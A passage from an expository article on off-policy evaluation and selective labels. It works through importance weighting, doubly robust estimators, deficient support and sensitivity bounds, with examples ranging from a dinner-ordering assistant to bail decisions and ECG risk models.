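$$w_i = \frac{\text{probability of the logged decision under the new rule}}{\text{probability of the logged decision under the old rule}} .$$

Suppose the developers are considering a rule that always orders on weekdays and always waits at weekends. As in the earlier example, the user cancels a quarter of the dinners they don't want, so the 540 weekday orders in the log led to 27 cancellations. Dividing by 0.9 gives an estimate of 30 cancellations under the new rule, and the 60 logged weekend requests again give an estimate of 120. To compare this rule with others, someone still has to decide how many requests one cancellation is worth. The weights only help estimate the feedback the user would have given, so they can't show how many dinners the user didn't want.

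### Combining weights with predictions

Another approach is to train a model on the evenings when the assistant waited, then average its predictions over all 1,000 evenings. Dudík and colleagues call this the *direct method*. It needs no propensities, but any error in the predictions carries over to the estimate. The model also learns mostly from situations in which the old rule waited, which may not be those that matter for the new rule.

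The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the predictions and uses the weights to correct them. If $\hat r(X_i)$ is the predicted chance of a request and $\hat e(X_i)$ is the recorded or estimated propensity to wait, then

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat r(X_i) + \frac{(1-D_i)\,\big(R_i-\hat r(X_i)\big)}{\hat e(X_i)}\right].$$

Take the 600 weekdays, and suppose the model predicts requests on 70% of them instead of 80%. That gives 420 requests. On the 60 weekdays when the assistant waited, the model predicted 42 requests and the user made 48, so the predictions fell short by 6. Dividing by 0.1 gives a correction of 60, which brings the estimate to the true 480. Now suppose the log wrongly gives the propensity as 0.2:

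| Method | Weekday requests, propensity correct (0.1) | Weekday requests, propensity wrong (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | 480 | 240 |
| Predictions alone, model wrong (70%) | 420 | 420 |
| Doubly robust, model wrong (70%) | 480 | 450 |
| Doubly robust, model correct (80%) | 480 | 480 |

The doubly robust estimate is right if either the model or the propensities are right. If the model is right, its prediction errors average zero, and dividing them by the wrong propensities doesn't change that. If the propensities are right, the weighted errors correct for the model's mistakes.

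When both the model and the propensity are wrong, Dudík and colleagues show that the bias of the doubly robust estimate is the average of $\Delta\,\delta$, where $\Delta$ is the model's error and $\delta = 1 - e/\hat e$ measures the error in the propensity. Here the model is short by 60 requests and $\delta$ is 0.5, so the estimate is short by 30. When both errors are small, their product is smaller still, but a large error in the propensity can make the estimate worse than the model's. If the log gave the propensity as 0.02, the doubly robust estimate would be 720 requests on 600 weekdays, further from the truth than the model's 420.

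Dudík and colleagues tested the three methods on nine public data sets. They knew the results of every possible choice in each case but hid all except one, picked at random. The direct method had by far the largest bias. The other two were unbiased, as the theory predicts when propensities are known, and the doubly robust estimates varied less.

### When a few evenings carry most of the weight

Small propensities make estimates unstable. The user would ask on 480 weekdays, but the assistant sees only the requests on days when it randomly chooses to wait. If it waits with probability $e$, the standard deviation of the weighted estimate, a measure of its typical error, is $\sqrt{480\,(1-e)/e}$.

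| Chance of waiting | Weekday requests expected in the log | Each counts as | Typical error in the estimate of 480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 240 | 2 | 22 |
| 10% | 48 | 10 | 66 |
| 1% | 4.8 | 100 | 218 |

In the last row, one more or one fewer request changes the estimate by 100. Good predictions help because the doubly robust estimate applies the weights only to the prediction errors. With a 10% chance of waiting and a model that correctly predicts 80%, its typical error falls from 66 to about 29. Some error remains because even a correct model can't predict on which weekdays a request will come.

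*Clipping* limits the weights. If no evening can count as more than five, the 48 weekday requests count as 240 instead of 480, and the overall estimate drops from 60% to 36%. The clipped estimate varies less from one log to another, but it is too low on average because clipping can only reduce the weighted number of requests.

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) uses a version that drops evenings with weights above the limit and calculates how much dropping them could change the estimate. With a limit of five, only the weekend evenings remain, and their requests account for 12% of all evenings. The dropped weekdays make up 60% of evenings and could each have brought zero or one request, so the true rate lies between 12% and 72%. When dropped evenings make the range this wide, the developers need to change how they collect data, but if the uncertainty comes mainly from the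 small number of evenings kept, they can collect more of the same data.

The 2012 paper tried this on the search engine Bing, where ads needed a minimum score to get a prominent place on the page. For five weeks, Bing multiplied that minimum by a random factor and logged 22 million results pages. The researchers used the log to estimate the effects of lowering the minimum by about 18%, and the estimates closely matched the results from a separate group of pages where Bing actually lowered it. The random factor slightly increased the number of prominent ads but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

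*Self-normalization* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of evenings. Suppose that by chance the assistant waits on 75 weekdays instead of 60 and gets 60 requests on them. Ordinary weighting gives $60/0.1 + 60/0.5 = 720$ requests, or 72%. The weights add up to 1,150, so self-normalization gives 720/1,150, or 62.6%, which is much closer to the truth.

This correction introduces its own bias, which is clearest in a small log. If the assistant has waited only once, the weight cancels out, and the estimate is 100% or 0% depending on that evening alone. Because the assistant waits more readily at weekends, that evening is more likely to fall on a weekend than one picked at random. The bias is roughly inversely proportional to the number of evenings in the log.

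Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that with enough data another correction does at least as well. It subtracts a fixed baseline $\beta$ from each signal before weighting and adds it back afterward:

$$\hat V_\beta = \beta + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,(R_i - \beta).$$

This is the doubly robust estimator with the same prediction for every evening. The best baseline for the dinner log is about 0.77, close to the weekday request rate, because weekdays carry the largest weights. With this baseline, the estimate from the log with 75 weekday waits is 60.5%. Developers who estimate the baseline from the same log add about as much bias as self-normalization does, but they can avoid this by using a separate part of the data for the baseline. Jeunen and Gupta still consider self-normalization a convenient default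 for very small logs.

### Recording the probability when the decision happens

All these methods except the direct method need the propensity of each logged decision. An assistant that randomizes its decisions can record it, but the recorded number must be the probability of the whole system's final decision. If one component chooses to wait with probability 0.2 and another overrides half of those choices, the true propensity of waiting is 0.1. Recording 0.2 would produce the error shown in the table above.

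Developers who didn't record propensities can try to reconstruct them. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) does this for a health coach built on a language model. Seven students discussed their own health data with the coach, which could search the web, run code or send email. The students rated 280 of its 350 responses from one to five stars. The researchers trained a model to estimate how likely the coach had been to use each tool and style of reply, then used weights based on these estimates to compare four rules for using tools. They capped each weight at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of cases.

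The reconstructed tool probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 16 percentage points on average. This error matters most for rare choices. If the true propensity is 0.2, the weight should be 5, but the estimated propensity could be 0.04 or 0.36, giving a weight of 25 or about 2.8.

Ozolcer and Bae also had to account for missing ratings, since users left a fifth of the responses unrated. They estimated the chance that a user would rate each response and divided by that chance as well, so ratings from users who seldom gave them counted for more. This works if the ratings are missing at random, but not if people skip them because they are annoyed in ways the log doesn't record.

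Using a tool in every response had the highest overall score, 0.304, compared with 0.044 for never using one, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.001 to 0.524. It also scored lower than never using tools on both satisfaction and objective results. The overall score combines these two measures, weighting them differently according to a user's health literacy. For users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, constant tool use lowered estimated satisfaction by 1.4 standard deviations. With seven people in four groups, at least one group had a single member, so these figures are more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence about users.

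For some language-model agents, the log mixes several versions with unknown probabilities. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) avoids weights by training a model to simulate what would happen under a new agent. The estimate then depends on how realistic the simulation is, much as the direct method depends on the accuracy of its predictions.

Recording the probability at the time also protects against some errors caused by unrecorded information. Suppose the assistant with a microphone waits on 5% of the weekdays when it hears the user sighing at the fridge and on 30% of the others. If the user sighs on exactly the 480 weekdays when they want dinner, the assistant waits on 24 of those and 36 of the rest, so the log shows 60 waits and 24 requests. Reconstructing the propensity from the log gives 0.1 and an estimate of 240 requests, half the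 true number. A prediction model doesn't help, because it is trained on the same 60 evenings, when the user asked 40% of the time.

But if the assistant saved the probability it used, each of the 24 requests has a propensity of 0.05, and the weighted total is $24/0.05 = 480$. The proof of unbiasedness requires only the true chance of waiting on each evening, whatever information went into it, so the audio isn't needed. This weighting fails if the assistant always orders when it hears a sigh, because then the log contains no requests to weight.

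### A fixed threshold leaves nothing to reweight

The threshold rule described earlier orders on every weekday and waits on every weekend day, so its log contains 120 requests, all from weekends. Each has a weight of 1, and there are no weekday requests to weight. The weighted estimate for always waiting is therefore 120 in 1,000, or 12%, but the true rate is 60%.

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims prove in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) that the shortfall equals the average signal from the actions the old rule never took. Here the shortfall is 80% of the 60% of evenings that fall on weekdays, or 48 percentage points, and more data doesn't reduce it. Self-normalization gives 120 out of 400, or 30%, which is only the weekend rate. A doubly robust estimate would use the model's predictions for weekdays, but the log has no weekday requests to correct them. Reconstructing the propensities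 may hide this problem. A fitted model might estimate a 2% chance of waiting on weekdays, which avoids division by zero even though the log still contains no weekday requests.

A common warning sign of weak overlap is a low *effective sample size*, which *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) describes as an established diagnostic. It is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the lottery log, the 260 evenings of waiting count as about 147 equally weighted ones. In the threshold log, all 400 have the same weight, so the effective sample size is 400 and the worse log looks better. The sum of the weights reveals the problem, because it is only 400 when it should be close to 1,000, the number of evenings.

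The failure is more dangerous when software uses the estimates to choose a new rule. Suppose the assistant looks for the rule with the fewest requests and cancellations, assuming that a well-served user rarely has to say anything. Its current rule produces 120 weekend requests and 30 weekday cancellations. The opposite rule, which waits on weekdays and orders at weekends, has an estimated total of zero because the log contains no examples of either choice. It would actually lead to 480 requests and 70 cancellations. Self-normalization can also favor rules that move away from the data, as *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) points out, because dividing by a smaller sum of weights raises the estimate.

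Sachdeva and colleagues consider three remedies: forbidding actions the old rule never took, predicting their results from similar cases, and considering only new rules that seldom take them. They found the last particularly effective in systems with many possible actions, but it offers little to an assistant that only chooses between ordering and waiting. With the threshold log, forbidding untried actions leaves only the current rule, and predicting weekday requests from weekend ones would give 30% instead of 80%.

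According to Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), large commercial systems commonly use fixed rules because choosing randomly among many actions can be inefficient and risky. Their paper, *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, proposes using the randomness in users' behavior instead. A shop that always lists three products in the same order still gets some clicks on the third. If a new order would make people twice as likely to click on that product, each logged purchase that followed a click on it can count double in the estimate for the new order. This assumes that whether someone buys a product after clicking doesn't depend on what else was on the list.

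The method works because a list gives every product some chance of a click. When dinner arrives before the user asks for it, the user has no comparable chance to show that they would have asked. The developers can report a range of possible values, or have the assistant wait for a request on some randomly chosen weekdays. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) treats the second option as a trade-off between choosing actions known to do well and trying actions a future rule might take.

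### When tonight's request depends on earlier dinners

Weighting each evening separately assumes that earlier decisions don't affect tonight's signal. This assumption fails for the user who got used to dinner arriving and now asks on only 30 of the 60 weekdays when the assistant waits. Dividing 30 by 0.1 gives 300 weekday requests, but the user would have made 480 if the assistant had always waited. The 300 still correctly estimates how often the user would ask if the assistant waited on a given evening after behaving as usual on earlier ones.

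To evaluate a rule that applies every evening, the weights have to cover the whole sequence of decisions. Tang and colleagues recommend *per-decision* weights for assistants that take the initiative. Let $a_k$ be the decision on evening $k$ and $h_k$ everything recorded before it. Under a new rule $\pi$ and an old rule $\mu$, the signal on evening $t$ gets the weight

$$w_t = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \frac{\pi(a_k \mid h_k)}{\mu(a_k \mid h_k)} .$$

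The product stops at evening $t$ because later decisions can't affect an earlier signal.

Suppose the assistant tosses a fair coin every evening to decide whether to wait, and the effects of a dinner never last beyond Sunday. An estimate of requests under constant waiting counts a request on Monday as 2, and one on Tuesday as 4 if the assistant also waited on Monday. A request on Sunday counts as 128, but only if the assistant waited all week. A log of 1,000 evenings covers about 143 weeks, and the assistant will wait all week in only about one of them, so the estimate for Sundays depends on roughly one Sunday. With the earlier lottery, which waits on one weekday in ten, five weekdays of waiting in a row would happen about once in 1,900 years.

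Sachdeva and colleagues note that the variance grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, and a better method can't always prevent this. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) constructs two environments that produce identical records except on rare, informative runs. If each run has probability $p$ of being informative, then after $n$ runs even the best method picks the wrong environment with probability $\tfrac12(1-p)^n$. With $p = 1/128$ and $n = 143$, this probability is about 16%.

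Small changes to a rule are much easier to evaluate. If the new rule waits on 12% of weekdays instead of 10%, each evening of waiting multiplies the weight by 1.2, and each evening of ordering multiplies it by about 0.98. Five evenings of waiting in a row give a weight of only about 2.5.

Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, tested a way to evaluate larger changes. In a simulated shop, a GPT-5 nano agent handled customers' orders by calling software tools. Each time the agent proposed a call, a coin toss determined whether a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, reviewed it first. The reviewer could approve the call, replace it or ask the customer for more information. The researchers recorded whether the task succeeded in each of 2,280 runs.

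They wanted to evaluate nine rules, such as reviewing every request for order details and nothing else. Few long runs would match any of these rules by chance, so they used a fitted formula rather than products of weights. The formula estimates how much one review changes the chance of success in each kind of situation. The method works backward from the last decision in a run, adjusting the result for each difference between the reviews that took place and those the rule would have required. Every run can then help evaluate every rule.

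To check the results, Sawarni and colleagues also ran each rule directly 456 times, for a total of 4,104 runs. All nine rules improved on never reviewing in both sets of estimates. For eight of the nine, the direct estimate fell within the 95% confidence interval from the reused runs. The estimates from the reused runs assume that the fitted formula has the right form, which the coin tosses don't guarantee.

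They needed no such assumption for a narrower question, the effect of reviewing one call while later reviews continue at random. In another simulation, where an agent operated a phone, reviewing calls about time and calculations raised the score by an estimated 1.8 points, with an interval that included zero. For the tool that builds a timestamp alone, the estimate was 6.9 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 12.6. The researchers regard such findings as candidates for a further trial because they examined many tools and didn't adjust the intervals for that.

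A dinner assistant could randomize its decisions in the same way, but its results would be harder to interpret than the simulated shop's. The shop has a definite record of whether a task succeeded, and each run starts with a customer unaffected by earlier reviews.

### Learning when to speak from old conversations

Some developers skip evaluating alternatives and train an assistant to follow experts. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded in Reality*, did this for an assistant that questions people about their symptoms before recommending a medicine. They trained it on 1,600 of their 2,000 conversations between pharmacists and patients. For each point in a conversation, a language model read what followed and listed the important facts the pharmacist went on to learn. The assistant earned a reward for asking about one of those facts, or for stopping if none remained.

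On the other 400 conversations, the share of a small model's questions that precisely targeted a missing fact rose from 13% to 41%. When it was time to stop asking, the model stopped 93% of the time, up from 16%. Wei and colleagues then put a larger model into a commercial service with thousands of daily users. In a four-week test, it gathered complete information in 93% of conversations, and the share that led to a purchase was 1.87 times that of a human service. However, the comparison used the human service's past records, and a purchase doesn't show that the person needed the medicine.

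This method needs no propensities because it doesn't estimate what would have followed a question the pharmacist didn't ask. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't allow true counterfactual reasoning, and that the assistant inherits the pharmacists' habits, such as finishing within three to five turns. If pharmacists never ask about allergies, the assistant gets no reward for asking about them. An assistant trained this way on its own dinner log would have no expert to follow and would learn to repeat its past decisions.

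If the agent works entirely in software, developers can try every option. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) copies the environment at a decision point, forces each permitted intervention in a separate copy and scores what follows. Even then, the best action changed over three rounds of labeling at 345 of 725 decision points. Intervening continuously lowered the agent's benchmark score, while a rule that handed back control after three repeated choices raised it on average. Developers can't copy a person, so an assistant that serves people has to rely on past occasions when it happened to decide differently.

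## Decisions based on information the log lacks

*Unrecorded information* is any fact that influenced both the decision and the outcome but is missing from the data. For example, a judge sees the defendant as well as the file, and evasive answers may make her more likely to detain someone even though the court doesn't record them. Reweighting can't correct for this because it gives two released defendants with the same file the same weight. It changes how much each kind of file counts but not the failure rate within each kind, which the judge's choices distorted.

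The dinner assistant with a microphone orders more often when it hears the user sigh, and it has the same problem if it doesn't save its probabilities of ordering. On weekdays when the assistant waits, the user asks 40% of the time, which is half the true rate. Reweighting by the kind of day doesn't change that figure.

### Models that rank patients backward

Unrecorded information can cause worse problems than a shifted rate. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studies models that predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors confirm the diagnosis by catheterization, threading a thin tube to the heart. Some forms of the illness show clearly on an ECG, while others can leave it normal. Doctors also consider symptoms and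 blood tests, which the models aren't given.

These invented figures show what can go wrong:

| ECG | Patients | Ill | Tested | Ill among tested | Ill among untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,000 | 100 | 135 | 90 (67%) | 10 of 865 (1%) |
| Abnormal | 1,000 | 300 | 900 | 270 (30%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

Doctors test nine in ten patients with an abnormal ECG, whether or not they are ill. When the ECG is normal, they test 90 of the 100 ill patients because of their chest pain or blood results, and only 45 of the 900 healthy ones. A model trained on the tested patients therefore predicts more than twice the risk for a normal ECG as for an abnormal one. Among untested patients, those with a normal ECG are actually at lower risk. Weighting the tested patients by ECG result doesn't correct the error, because all 135 with a normal ECG get the same weight and 67% of them are still ill.

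Schubert and colleagues looked for this pattern in emergency-department records from an urban hospital. They trained three ECG models to predict who would get a stent or bypass within ten days, using 2,437 visits that led to catheterization. Among catheterized patients, the models' ranking scores were 0.740 to 0.770, where 0.5 is chance. The other 65,854 visits involved neither catheterization nor a stress test, so the researchers instead checked whether the models predicted major cardiovascular events in the next 30 days. The scores for these visits were 0.381 to 0.478, meaning that patients the models rated as lower risk tended to have more of these events.

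The team also trained a separate model for each form of the illness, using ECGs from 18,909 patients in Chongqing, all of whom had had their arteries imaged. On the untested patients at the first hospital, models of three kinds of heart attack scored 0.680 to 0.709. A model of all forms combined scored 0.517, and a model of unstable angina, which often leaves no trace on an ECG, scored 0.310. Among the tenth of patients with the lowest predicted risk under the angina model, 34.3% had a major event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth with the highest.

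The angina result has another possible explanation. Almost nobody in the Chongqing data had both unstable angina and a heart attack, so the angina model learned to give low scores to ECGs that showed heart attacks. That could reverse its ranking of major events even without selective testing. The model also ranked catheterized patients backward, with a score of 0.402. The three models trained on stents and bypasses are better evidence for the effect of testing, although a major event is only a rough sign of a missed diagnosis.

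In a simulation that isolates the mechanism, 70% of the ill patients had a form of the illness that the model's input couldn't reveal, and testing depended partly on a clinical sign hidden from the model. The ranking score among untested patients was 0.378 both without weights and with weights based on the model's input. It rose to 0.638 with weights that also used the hidden sign, even though the model still didn't receive the sign when making predictions. Training only on the detectable form also gave 0.638. Either remedy works, but the weights require a record of why doctors tested each patient, and training on the detectable form requires labels that distinguish the forms of the illness.

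### Using lenient judges to test an algorithm

A court usually can't recover what a judge noticed, but it may have other judges who would have released the same defendant. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses these differences between judges in a method called *contraction*, which compares an algorithm with judges without filling in missing outcomes. Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to lenient judges and another 1,000 to strict ones. The lenient judges release 900, and 120 of them miss their court date. The strict judges release 600, and 60 of them miss theirs.

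1. Take the 900 defendants whom the lenient judges released. Every one of them has a recorded outcome.
2. Let an algorithm, trained on other cases, rank the 900 by predicted risk from their files.
3. Have it refuse the riskiest 300, so that 600 of the original 1,000 remain released.
4. Count the failures among those 600. Suppose there are 40.
5. Compare this with the strict judges, who also released 600 of 1,000. The algorithm has 40 failures and the judges have 60.

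The method works because the algorithm only detains more people, so it never releases anyone whose outcome is unknown. Random assignment matters because it makes the two groups of defendants alike in everything, including how evasive they seem. The judges must also differ in leniency, and must affect the outcome only through their release decisions. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a manual for such studies, states that last condition for any decision-maker whose assignment researchers use this way. The condition would fail if strict judges also made the people they released wear electronic tags, since the tags might explain some of the difference in missed court dates.

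Contraction can't evaluate a rule more lenient than the most lenient judges, so in the example it can't show what would happen if a court released 950 defendants. Mathioudakis, in *A Causal Approach for Selective Labels*, regards the need for judges at each release rate as a major drawback and proposes predicting failures from recorded features instead. This method works at any release rate, but it assumes that released and detained defendants with the same features would fail equally often, which is the assumption that contraction was meant to avoid.

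The comparison is also limited because the 100 defendants whom the lenient judges detained stay detained under the algorithm's rule. If the judges detained them for giving evasive answers, the algorithm's results benefit from information it never had. The comparison therefore measures how well the algorithm does after a lenient judge has already detained some defendants, which may be better than it would do alone.

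### The New York bail results

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied this approach to 758,027 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 that involved a pretrial release decision. They estimated that detaining defendants by predicted risk could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or reduce the number of people detained by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. In their main analysis, "crime" meant failing to appear in court.

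Those headline figures come from simulations that released some defendants whom judges had detained, so the researchers had to estimate their outcomes from released defendants with similar files. The contraction analysis didn't require this, and its results also favored the algorithm. It suggested that stricter judges chose the extra people they detained from across the range of predicted risk instead of starting with the riskiest.

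But a judge who departs from the algorithm isn't necessarily predicting badly. She may have seen something in the courtroom or want to be more lenient with young defendants. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, looked for decisions that neither explanation could justify. Their model lets a judge have any private information about risk and preferences that vary with a few recorded characteristics, such as race and age. Among defendants who share those characteristics, she should release everyone below some level of risk and detain everyone above it.

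Suppose the most lenient judges release 90% of defendants in some low-risk group, and 9% of the whole group are released and miss court. Even if the detained 10% would all have missed court too, at most 19% of the group would miss court if everyone were released. Another judge detains 30% of the same kind of defendants, and 7% of her whole group are released and miss court. The defendants she detained who would have missed court are then at most 12% of the group (19% minus 7%), which is 40% of those she detained. If she also releases people from a higher-risk group who miss court 45% of the time, she is releasing some defendants who are riskier than some she detains. Her impressions of defendants in the courtroom can't justify these decisions if those impressions led her to accurate predictions.

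Rambachan and Ludwig tested the 25 busiest judges, who had heard 243,118 cases. At least five of them (20%) made systematic mistakes of this kind, treating low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike. A statistical rule would do at least as well as these judges' decisions under a range of views about how harmful detention is compared with a missed court date.

This supports Kleinberg and colleagues' conclusion for some of the 25 judges but leaves the question open for most. Those judges may be using courtroom information well or making mistakes the test can't detect. The test also depends on a correct list of the characteristics that judges care about for their own sake. If a judge is lenient with married defendants and the data omit marriage, the test may count that preference as a mistake. Rambachan and Ludwig add that New York changed its bail rules substantially in 2019, so the results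 may not describe its courts today.

### Heckman's correction and its excluded variable

Contraction stops at the release rate of the most lenient judges. The economist James Heckman's selection correction, published in 1979, extrapolates to what would happen if everyone were accepted. In a lending example, let $Y_i^*$ be the amount that applicant $i$ would repay, and let $Z_i$ be a variable that affects acceptance but not repayment. The model has two equations:

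$$Y_i^* = X_i\beta + \varepsilon_i, \qquad D_i = 1 \ \text{ if } \ X_i\gamma + Z_i\delta + u_i > 0.$$

Here $u_i$ stands for whatever the loan officer noticed but didn't record, and $\varepsilon_i$ for unrecorded influences on repayment. If officers are good at spotting reliable people, the two are positively correlated, and accepted applicants repay more than their files suggest. Heckman assumed that $u_i$ and $\varepsilon_i$ follow a joint normal distribution. With the variance of $u_i$ set to 1, the average repayment among accepted applicants is

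$$E[Y_i^* \mid X_i, Z_i, D_i = 1] = X_i\beta + s\,\lambda(a_i), \qquad \lambda(a) = \frac{\phi(a)}{\Phi(a)},$$

where $a_i = X_i\gamma + Z_i\delta$, $s$ is the covariance of $u_i$ and $\varepsilon_i$, and $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the normal density and cumulative probability. The term $\lambda$ is large when acceptance is rare and falls to zero when it is certain.

Suppose a bank randomly assigns applicants with similar files to two loan officers. One accepts half of them and recovers an average of $700 on a $1,000 loan, while the other accepts 80% and recovers $610. At those acceptance rates, $\lambda$ is about 0.80 and 0.35. A straight line through the two points reaches $\lambda = 0$ at about $540, which is the model's estimate of the average repayment if the bank accepted everyone.

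In this example the officer is the excluded variable, meaning one that appears in the acceptance equation but not in the repayment equation. Such a variable must change the chance of acceptance, have no direct effect on repayment, and be unrelated to anything unrecorded that affects repayment. The officer would not meet these conditions if lenient officers also chased late payments less, or if the bank sent difficult applicants to its strictest officer. Without an excluded variable, the correction relies entirely on the curvature of $\lambda$, which is nearly straight over much of its range and so is hard to separate from the effects of the recorded features. The answer then comes largely from assuming a normal distribution. Even with an excluded variable, a straight line always fits two officers perfectly, so testing the assumption requires at least a third.

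Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, drop the normal distribution and ask what random assignment alone can establish. With two groups of judges, their formula for the failure rate divides the difference in failures by the difference in releases. In the bail example, that gives

$$\frac{120 - 60}{900 - 600} = 20\%.$$

If strict judges release only people whom lenient judges would also release, this is the failure rate among the 300 extra defendants the lenient judges released. It applies to all defendants only if those 300 are typical. An overall rate of 20% would mean 200 failures in 1,000, so 80 of the 100 people whom even the lenient judges detained would have missed court if released. This is possible, but there is no evidence for it in the data.

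Chen and colleagues show that the formula is right only if, among people with the same recorded features, the judge's effect on someone's chance of release is unrelated to that person's risk. This condition holds if the data include everything that predicts failure, or if every judge adjusts the chance of release by the same amount in response to unrecorded facts. They consider the condition too strong for many real settings, so randomly assigning people to judges isn't enough to get a single answer.

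Leniency is also hard to estimate when many judges each have few cases, because their observed release rates are noisy. *Leniency Designs* recommends an estimator that remains unbiased in that situation.

### A range instead of a single answer

If no assumption about the missing outcomes seems safe, an analyst can make none. In the dinner log, the share of evenings on which the user would ask if the assistant waited is

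$$P(R = 1) = P(R = 1, D = 0) + P(R = 1 \mid D = 1)\,P(D = 1).$$

The log supplies everything except $P(R = 1 \mid D = 1)$, the rate on evenings when the assistant ordered first, which must lie between 0 and 1. Therefore

$$P(R = 1, D = 0) \;\le\; P(R = 1) \;\le\; P(R = 1, D = 0) + P(D = 1).$$

The threshold rule's log contains 120 weekend requests, and the user might have asked on none of the 600 weekdays or on all of them, so the true share is between 12% and 72%. The width of that range is the share of evenings when the assistant ordered, so ten more years of the same log wouldn't narrow it. If the user never cancels a dinner they would have asked for, the 30 weekday cancellations show that at least 30 weekday dinners were unwanted, which lowers the upper limit to 69%.

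Chen and colleagues show how records from several decision-makers can narrow such a range. Based on the lenient judges' records, the failure rate is between 12% and 22%, since 120 people failed and 100 were detained. Based on the strict judges' records, it is between 6% and 46%. Because defendants were randomly assigned, both ranges describe the same population, and the rate must lie in both. The strict judges' records don't narrow the range here, but those judges might be the more lenient group for another kind of defendant, so the analyst can use the tightest limits for each kind.

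To test this, Chen and colleagues took 10,459 home loans with known outcomes, invented ten loan officers and hid the outcomes of loans the officers would have refused. Models trained to do well in the worst case within each range were more accurate than models trained only on accepted loans, and their advantage grew as the officers relied more on hidden information. The worst-case models also beat models based on the single-answer formula, even when the formula's condition held. The researchers suspect that the formula's ratio is hard to estimate reliably.

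### Limiting how much the missing information can matter

Worst-case limits allow for absurd possibilities, such as a user who wants dinner on every weekday when the assistant orders and on almost none when it waits. *Sensitivity analysis* rules out the extremes by stating how large the effect of unrecorded information could be. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, uses a limit on odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Let $p$ be the rate among observed cases and $q$ the rate among hidden cases with the same recorded features. If their odds differ by at most a factor of $\Gamma$, then

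$$\frac{p}{p + \Gamma(1-p)} \;\le\; q \;\le\; \frac{\Gamma p}{1 - p + \Gamma p}.$$

When $\Gamma = 1$, hidden and observed cases have the same rate, and the data are missing at random. The formula needs some observed cases of every kind, so it cannot be applied to the threshold log, which contains no cases of waiting on a weekday. An analyst could assume that weekdays resemble weekends to within some factor, but that would be a guess about the user's week rather than about unrecorded information.

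The log from the assistant with a microphone does contain some weekday waiting: 24 requests on 60 evenings, with 540 evenings hidden.

| Limit on the difference in odds ($\Gamma$) | Weekday requests if it always waited | Share of weekdays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 40% |
| 2 | 159 to 333 | 27% to 55% |
| 4 | 101 to 417 | 17% to 69% |
| 9 | 61 to 487 | 10% to 81% |
| No limit | 24 to 564 | 4% to 94% |

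Only the last two rows include the true figure, 480. Someone who assumed $\Gamma = 2$ would report a fairly narrow range that excludes it, and could not detect the error from the log. A sensitivity analysis is most useful for finding how large $\Gamma$ must be before a conclusion fails. For example, the claim that the user wants dinner on fewer than 60% of weekdays holds at $\Gamma = 2$ but not at $\Gamma = 4$.

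In this example, the assistant orders on 95% of the weekdays when it hears sighing and on 70% of the others. The odds of ordering are 19 to 1 and 7 to 3, which differ by a factor of about 8.1. An odds ratio is the same in both directions, so the odds that the user wants dinner differ by the same factor between the evenings when the assistant orders and those when it waits. $\Gamma$ therefore also limits how strongly the unrecorded sighs can influence the decision.

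Mansouri applies the limit to a model's worst errors. A lender may care less about average error than about average loss in, say, the worst 5% of cases, a measure called *conditional value-at-risk*. Missing outcomes can make it impossible to compare even two simple models on this measure. Suppose a lender knows the outcomes for a quarter of borrowers, half of whom defaulted. One model always predicts default and another never does, so they do equally well on the known cases. If none of the other borrowers would default, the model that never predicts default is wrong for 12.5% of all borrowers. Its error rate in its worst half of cases is then 25%, compared with 100% for the other model. If all of the other borrowers would default, the two rates are reversed.

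Finding some of the hidden outcomes can narrow the range. A hospital might use another hospital's records to learn what happened to patients it lost track of. Mansouri proves that, for a fixed model and loss cutoff, the cheapest approach is to look first for the outcomes that would remove the most uncertainty per dollar. In a test that hid known loan repayments, recovering about 16% of them this way removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty, while recovering the same share at random removed 16%.

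### Comparing algorithms when outcomes are missing

The ranges of possible error counts for two algorithms can overlap even when one algorithm is certainly better. Suppose 700 of 1,000 applicants have known outcomes. The first algorithm makes 90 errors on them, the second makes 60, and the two agree about the remaining 300. The first could then make 90 to 390 errors in total, and the second 60 to 360. But both make the same errors on the remaining 300, so the second makes 30 fewer in total whatever the missing outcomes are.

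*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* extends this reasoning to trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. An algorithm is on the *frontier* if no alternative improves accuracy for one of two groups, or reduces unfairness between them, without worsening another of these measures. Whether a better alternative exists can matter under US employment law, since an employer may have to abandon a selection procedure if a less discriminatory one would serve its purposes as well.

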